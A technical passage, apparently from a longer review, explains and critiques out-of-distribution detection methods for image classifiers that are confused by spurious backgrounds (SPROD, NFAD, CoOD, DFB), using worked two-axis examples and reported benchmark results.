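Suppose features have a core axis and a background axis, leaving aside the scaling to length one. Class A has 90 images at (0.5, 1) and 10 at (0.5, −1). Class B has 90 images at (−0.5, −1) and 10 at (−0.5, 1). An OOD image at (0, 1) resembles neither class but has class A's usual background.

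| Image | Position | Distance to nearest mean before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, majority | (0.5, 1) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Class A, minority | (0.5, −1) | 1.02 | 0 |
| OOD image | (0, 1) | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The initial class means are (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.8). Class A's minority images are 1.80 from their own mean but only 1.02 from class B's, so stage 2 separates them from the majority. The same happens in class B, by symmetry. Minority images make up 10% of the known images, so before refinement, a threshold that keeps 95% of known images must be at least 1.02, which also accepts the OOD image at 0.54. After refinement, each of the four groups has its own mean and all known images are at distance 0, so the detector can reject the OOD image without rejecting any known images. The AUROC rises from 90% to 100%, and FPR95 falls from 100% to 0%.

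The gain comes entirely from the known images, because the OOD image ends up slightly closer to a mean than before. Zohrabi and colleagues explain the method differently, writing that the initial means are biased towards the majority groups, which brings spurious OOD images too close to them, and that refinement reduces this bias and aligns the means with the core features. In the example, however, class A's main mean moves from 0.8 to 1 on the background axis, so it matches the majority's background more closely.

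Literally removing the bias would mean averaging the two groups of a class with equal weight, which puts class A's mean at (0.5, 0). This moves the OOD image away to a distance of 1.12, but every known image is then at distance 1. The gap between known and OOD images is only 0.12, compared with 0.50 for separate group means, and even a little scatter would close it. To find out which explanation fits a real network, a builder can record the distances of known and OOD images separately, before and after refinement.

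Using a separate mean for each group also has limits. If the known images scatter around their group means with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, 95% of them lie within about 0.49 of their mean, so the OOD image at 0.50 is only just outside that range.

### When there are no errors to learn from

SPROD finds minority groups through classification errors, so it can miss them if the class means already classify well. Suppose the core features in the example are twice as strong, at 1 and −1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. Class A's minority images are then 1.80 from their own mean and 2.01 from class B's. Because the stronger core features leave no errors for Stage 2 to find, it creates no new means and the refinement has no effect. The threshold has to reach 1.80 to keep 95% of the known images, so the detector accepts the OOD image at 1.02.

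With stage 3, a few errors are enough to prevent this. Suppose one of class A's ten minority images lies at (0.8, −1.2) instead, and class B has a mirrored counterpart. This image is nearer to the wrong class, so stage 2 gives it its own mean. The other nine minority images are 0.28 from that mean and 1.82 from the main one, so stage 3 moves them to the new one. Nearly all known images then lie within 0.03 of a mean, while the OOD image is 1.00 away.

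With many classes, SPROD may create too many means. It can create up to $C$ means for each of the $C$ classes, or $C^2$ in total, which is 576 for 24 classes and 10,000 for 100. Some of these may come from a single training image. An OOD image near one stray or mislabelled photograph can then be accepted as in-distribution, as it can with a nearest-neighbour score at $k = 1$. With only two classes, SPROD may create too few means, because it is limited to two per class. In UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both vary, one mean has to represent three different minority groups.

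### How much SPROD improves on existing scores

SPROD's average AUROC over the five spurious OOD tests with a frozen ResNet-50 was 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for nearest neighbours, the next best score. Its average FPR95 was 49.1%, compared with 58.4% for nearest neighbours, so SPROD still accepted about half of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

SPROD's advantage is mostly its consistency across datasets. Compared with the best existing score on each dataset, it gained 0.2 points of AUROC or less on Waterbirds, Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, 3.8 on CelebA and 5.6 on UrbanCars. But a different existing score was best on almost every dataset, and a builder may not know beforehand which to choose. SPROD also has no settings to tune, whereas nearest neighbours needs a value of $k$.

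Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten frozen networks. SPROD had the highest average with each, by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so the choice of network doesn't explain the result.

CelebA is the clear exception to SPROD's good results. SPROD reached 61.6% there and accepted 93.7% of the bald men, while a detector that guessed at random would accept 95%. If the frozen network has few features for hair, as suggested earlier, the known groups barely differ on the core axis of the two-axis example, and an OOD image with a familiar gender cue lies close to one of the refined means. Refining the means can't add features that the network lacks. CelebA also has many labelling errors, which may produce means that don't correspond to any real group.

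It is less clear how much the refinement itself contributes. Zohrabi and colleagues compared the three stages only on Waterbirds. At $r = 0.5$, the plain class means from stage 1 were already competitive. At $r = 0.9$, all three versions did worse, but the complete method declined least. Nearest neighbours already performs almost perfectly on Waterbirds, so there is little room for improvement. The same comparison on UrbanCars would be more informative, since SPROD's lead is largest there.

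### Removing background directions from the features

SPROD keeps the background in the features and compares images with similar backgrounds. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the directions in which the background moves the features and deletes them. It does this for industrial anomaly detection, where a system learns from images of good products and has to find defects. In this setting, new lighting or a new background can look like a defect.

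NFAD uses a frozen network, DINOv3, to compute features for each small patch of an image, and trains a second network to reproduce these features on images of good products. The difference between the two feature vectors is the residual $r$. It tends to be large where a patch is unlike anything in the training images, so it serves as evidence of a defect.

To find the background directions, Cao and colleagues alter the training images in ways that should leave the product unchanged.

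1. They change the brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading of each image. In a second set of copies, they replace everything outside the product with a plain colour or noise.
2. For each patch, they subtract the original features from the altered ones. Whatever both versions have in common, including most of what describes the product, cancels.
3. They find the 16 directions in which these differences are largest for each of the two kinds of change, and combine them into a set of 32 perpendicular directions. The full feature vectors have 768 entries.

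If the columns of the matrix $V$ are these directions, each with length one, the corrected residual is

$$r' = r - V V^\top r .$$

The product $V^\top r$ measures how far the residual extends along each direction, and the formula subtracts that much. With $V = (0, 1)^\top$, a residual of (0.3, 2) becomes (0.3, 0).

In the two-axis example, projecting out the background axis puts the known images at distance 0 from their class means and the OOD image at 0.5, as SPROD does. The two methods differ on new backgrounds. A known object at (0.5, 3) lies 2.0 from the nearest of SPROD's means, so SPROD rejects it, but after projection its distance is 0. Projection is the better choice if the detector should accept known objects on new backgrounds, such as a gull in a kitchen.

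The projection can also reduce dilution. In the earlier example with 100 features, deleting 90 of the 99 irrelevant directions would triple the number of OOD images the detector rejects.

### What the projection gained and what it removed

Cao and colleagues tested NFAD mainly on AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aircraft engine blades. The detector trains on 521 images of good blades taken under one set of conditions. The 1,639 test images also include new backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The table gives AUROC in percent for AeBAD-S and for MVTec AD and VisA, two datasets in which the conditions hardly vary.

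| Version | AeBAD-S | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 86.7 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Removing directions with high variance in ordinary images | 90.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Removing directions found from altered images | 91.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

The projection adds 4.3 points on AeBAD-S, and most of that gain is possible without the altered images. The extra half point from the altered images may be smaller in practice, because the published 91.0% is the best of five training runs, which averaged 90.8%. The projection also improved results with all seven other frozen networks tried in place of DINOv3, by 0.3 to 20.1 points.

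Cao and colleagues take the larger gain on AeBAD-S as a sign that the projection mainly corrects for changed conditions. But the projection removed similar shares of the shortfall from a perfect score, 32% on AeBAD-S and about 40% on the other two datasets. In those two, defective products have the same surroundings as good ones, as in Zhang and Ranganath's factory. The projection may therefore also help when backgrounds are shared, though a scratch on a familiar product is a different kind of novelty from a boat among birds.

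The main risk is that the deleted directions also describe the object, as they did in NFAD's own tests. On AeBAD-S, the 32 deleted directions contained 42% of the squared length of residuals for defective patches and the same share for normal ones, whereas random directions would have contained about 4%. The projection also deleted 58% of the squared difference between the average defective residual and the average normal one, although it was supposed to preserve that difference.

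It still worked because normal and defective residuals shrank by similar proportions, while differences between conditions shrank more. Normal patches with a new background had residuals about 23% larger than those under the original conditions before the projection, and 10% larger after it. A new background was therefore less likely to make a normal image look defective.

This compensation does not apply when known and new objects, such as boats, are on the same lake. There is then no difference in conditions to remove, so deleting object features can only hurt the detector. Suppose the network represents boats and water partly with the same features, so that the single deleted direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). An object difference of (1, 0) then keeps only 64% of its squared length. The overlap could be considerable, since most boats in the network's pre-training images were probably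 on water.

When Cao and colleagues raised the number of deleted directions from 8 to 32 per kind of change, AUROC rose from 89.8% to 91.4%, but a measure of how well the detector outlines defects fell from 91.1% to 90.0%. To protect small defects, their outlining method deletes only directions that vary across whole images, and deletes less when the residual is concentrated in one place.

A builder could apply the same idea to bird photographs by pasting each cut-out bird onto several scenes and using the differences between the resulting feature vectors to find the directions to delete. This needs no OOD images, whereas Li and colleagues used them to select components, and the selection differed from one OOD set to another. But the directions come from birds, and changing the scene behind a boat may move its features differently. The projected features don't vary along the deleted directions,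 so their full covariance matrix has no inverse, and the builder has to estimate it only in the remaining directions to use the Mahalanobis distance. A linear reference classifier, trained on boats and birds before and after the projection, would show how much information about the object the projection destroyed.

### Scoring parts of the object

A detector can avoid the background in the image instead of removing it from the features. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that checks whether an image contains the parts that its apparent class should have. CoOD uses CLIP without retraining it.

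A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as a basket's body and handle. For a test image, CoOD uses heat maps from CLIP to locate the object, enlarges that region, and finds the area of each part. It then blurs everything outside the part and compares the result with the part's name. The component score for an image $x$ is

$$S_{\text{parts}}(x) = \max_y \; p(y \mid x)\, \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i=1}^{n_y} p(i \mid x_{y,i}) ,$$

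where $n_y$ is the number of parts of class $y$ and $x_{y,i}$ is the image with everything except part $i$ blurred.

The first factor, the class probability, still comes from the whole image, so the lake can raise it, but a familiar background can't produce a high score unless the parts match too. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" is 0.95 for both a gull and a boat. If the gull's head, beak, wings and legs average 0.8 and the corresponding regions of the boat average 0.2, the scores are 0.76 and 0.19.

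CoOD adds a second score for how the parts are arranged. It matches the parts to those in a small set of training images and checks whether their positions agree after shifting, rotating or stretching. This score is meant to detect unfamiliar objects made of familiar parts, such as a cup with its handle on the inside.

Liu and colleagues tested CoOD on ImageNet, with scenes, textures, plants and animals as OOD images, and on CUB, a set of bird photographs, where they treated some species as known and the rest as new. The table compares CoOD with MCM, the basic CLIP method. The table also includes a faster version of CoOD that compares the part names with the features of the whole image, without isolating the parts or blurring the background.

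| Method | ImageNet: AUROC (%) | ImageNet: FPR95 (%) | CUB: AUROC (%) | CUB: FPR95 (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.2 | 37.6 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 89 |
| Part names with whole-image features | 95.4 | 17.9 | 92.1 | 31.7 | 85 |
| Full CoOD | 96.2 | 18.6 | 95.2 | 22.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the part names alone. On ImageNet, the full method accepted slightly more OOD images than the fast one. The results are therefore good evidence that describing classes in more detail helps, but weaker evidence that separating the object from its background does.

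An experiment on 54 ImageNet classes better isolates the effect of separating the background. Blurring the area outside each part raised the component score's AUROC from 94.8% to 95.9%, and enlarging the object raised it further to 96.6%. The gains are modest, but the test doesn't match the backgrounds of known and new objects, so it may understate how much separation helps with a boat on a lake. The CUB test comes closer to matching backgrounds because different bird species often share habitats, but it doesn't control for habitat either.

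CoOD can also fail to find the object. If the heat map for "waterbird" highlights the water, the method enlarges the water and searches it for bird parts. Hidden parts also lower the score. A floating gull shows no legs, and if that part scores 0.1 while the other three still score 0.8, the component score falls from 0.76 to 0.59. The images used to set the threshold should therefore include floating and partly hidden birds.

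### The case for keeping the background as evidence

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, Ding and Pang (2024) argue that discounting the background wastes information, because a new background is sometimes easier to detect than a new object. Their method, DFB, scores the object and background separately, then combines the scores.

It starts from a classifier for $K$ classes and uses its activation maps to mark each pixel of the training images as object or background. A second round of training teaches the network to label every pixel with one of the $K$ classes or with an extra class for background. Averaging the features over all positions then turns this network back into an image classifier with $K + 1$ logits, without changing its weights. For a score based on logits, such as energy, the combination is

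$$S(x) = S_{\text{object}}(x) + \frac{S_{\text{background}}(x)}{T} ,$$

where $S_{\text{object}}$ comes from the first $K$ logits, $S_{\text{background}}$ is the extra logit, and $T = 2.5$ limits the background's influence. For softmax scores, DFB uses the logarithm of the background score. The extra training hardly affected accuracy, which changed by less than a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

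The table shows FPR95 in percent. Energy alone comes from the original classifier.

| Known images | OOD images | Background score alone | Energy alone | DFB with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 4.4 | 25.4 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.0 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 26.6 | 74.8 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.5 | 39.2 | 7.1 |
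| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 64.3 | 54.0 |

On scenes and textures, the background score alone did much better than the energy score. Ding and Pang consider the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 similar because both datasets come from the same larger collection. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, 89.2% of CIFAR-10 images were mistaken for known data using the background score, close to the 95% expected from guessing.

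This explanation fits the reverse test less well. The backgrounds are just as similar when CIFAR-10 is the known data, yet the background score rejected more than 60% of the CIFAR-100 images. The extra logit may respond both to new backgrounds and to how much of an image shows no known object. If so, it could help with images of empty lakes, which would be worth testing on Waterbirds.

The improvement from 64.3% to 54.0% in the last row cannot be credited to the background score either, since that score did so poorly by itself. The second round of training also changed the object features, which probably explains much of the gain. With ViM, a stronger score, DFB did slightly worse than the original on this pair, at 60.9% compared with 59.1%.

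### New backgrounds and shared backgrounds

In the earlier four-cell example, a known object adds 1 to an image's score and a familiar background adds 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the share of images accepted with and without the background's contribution, using thresholds that accept 95% of known objects on familiar backgrounds.

| Image | With background | Without background |
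|---|---|---|
| Gull on a lake | 95% | 95% |
| Gull in a kitchen | 36% | 95% |
| Boat on a lake | 74% | 74% |
| Cat in a kitchen | 9% | 74% |

Background evidence makes a large difference for the cat, but it also causes most gulls in kitchens to be rejected. It makes no difference for the boat, because the lake raises the gull's and the boat's scores equally and the threshold rises with them.

In practice, the background's contribution to the score can even make detection worse when backgrounds are shared, because some lakes look more typical than others. If this contribution varies with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the object, the detector accepts 88% of boats instead of 74%, because the differences between lakes hide part of the difference between gulls and boats. DFB's results for different values of $T$ are consistent with this. Giving the background less weight improved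 the detection of CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 was the known data, but made the detection of scenes worse.

A builder who expects both kinds of OOD image can set a separate threshold for each score, instead of adding the scores together, and reject any image that fails either one. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of known images and the two scores are independent, about 95% of known images pass both. Separate thresholds also show which score caused a rejection. A camera owner can then treat a run of background failures as a sign that the camera has moved, and keep the labels of animals that pass the object threshold.
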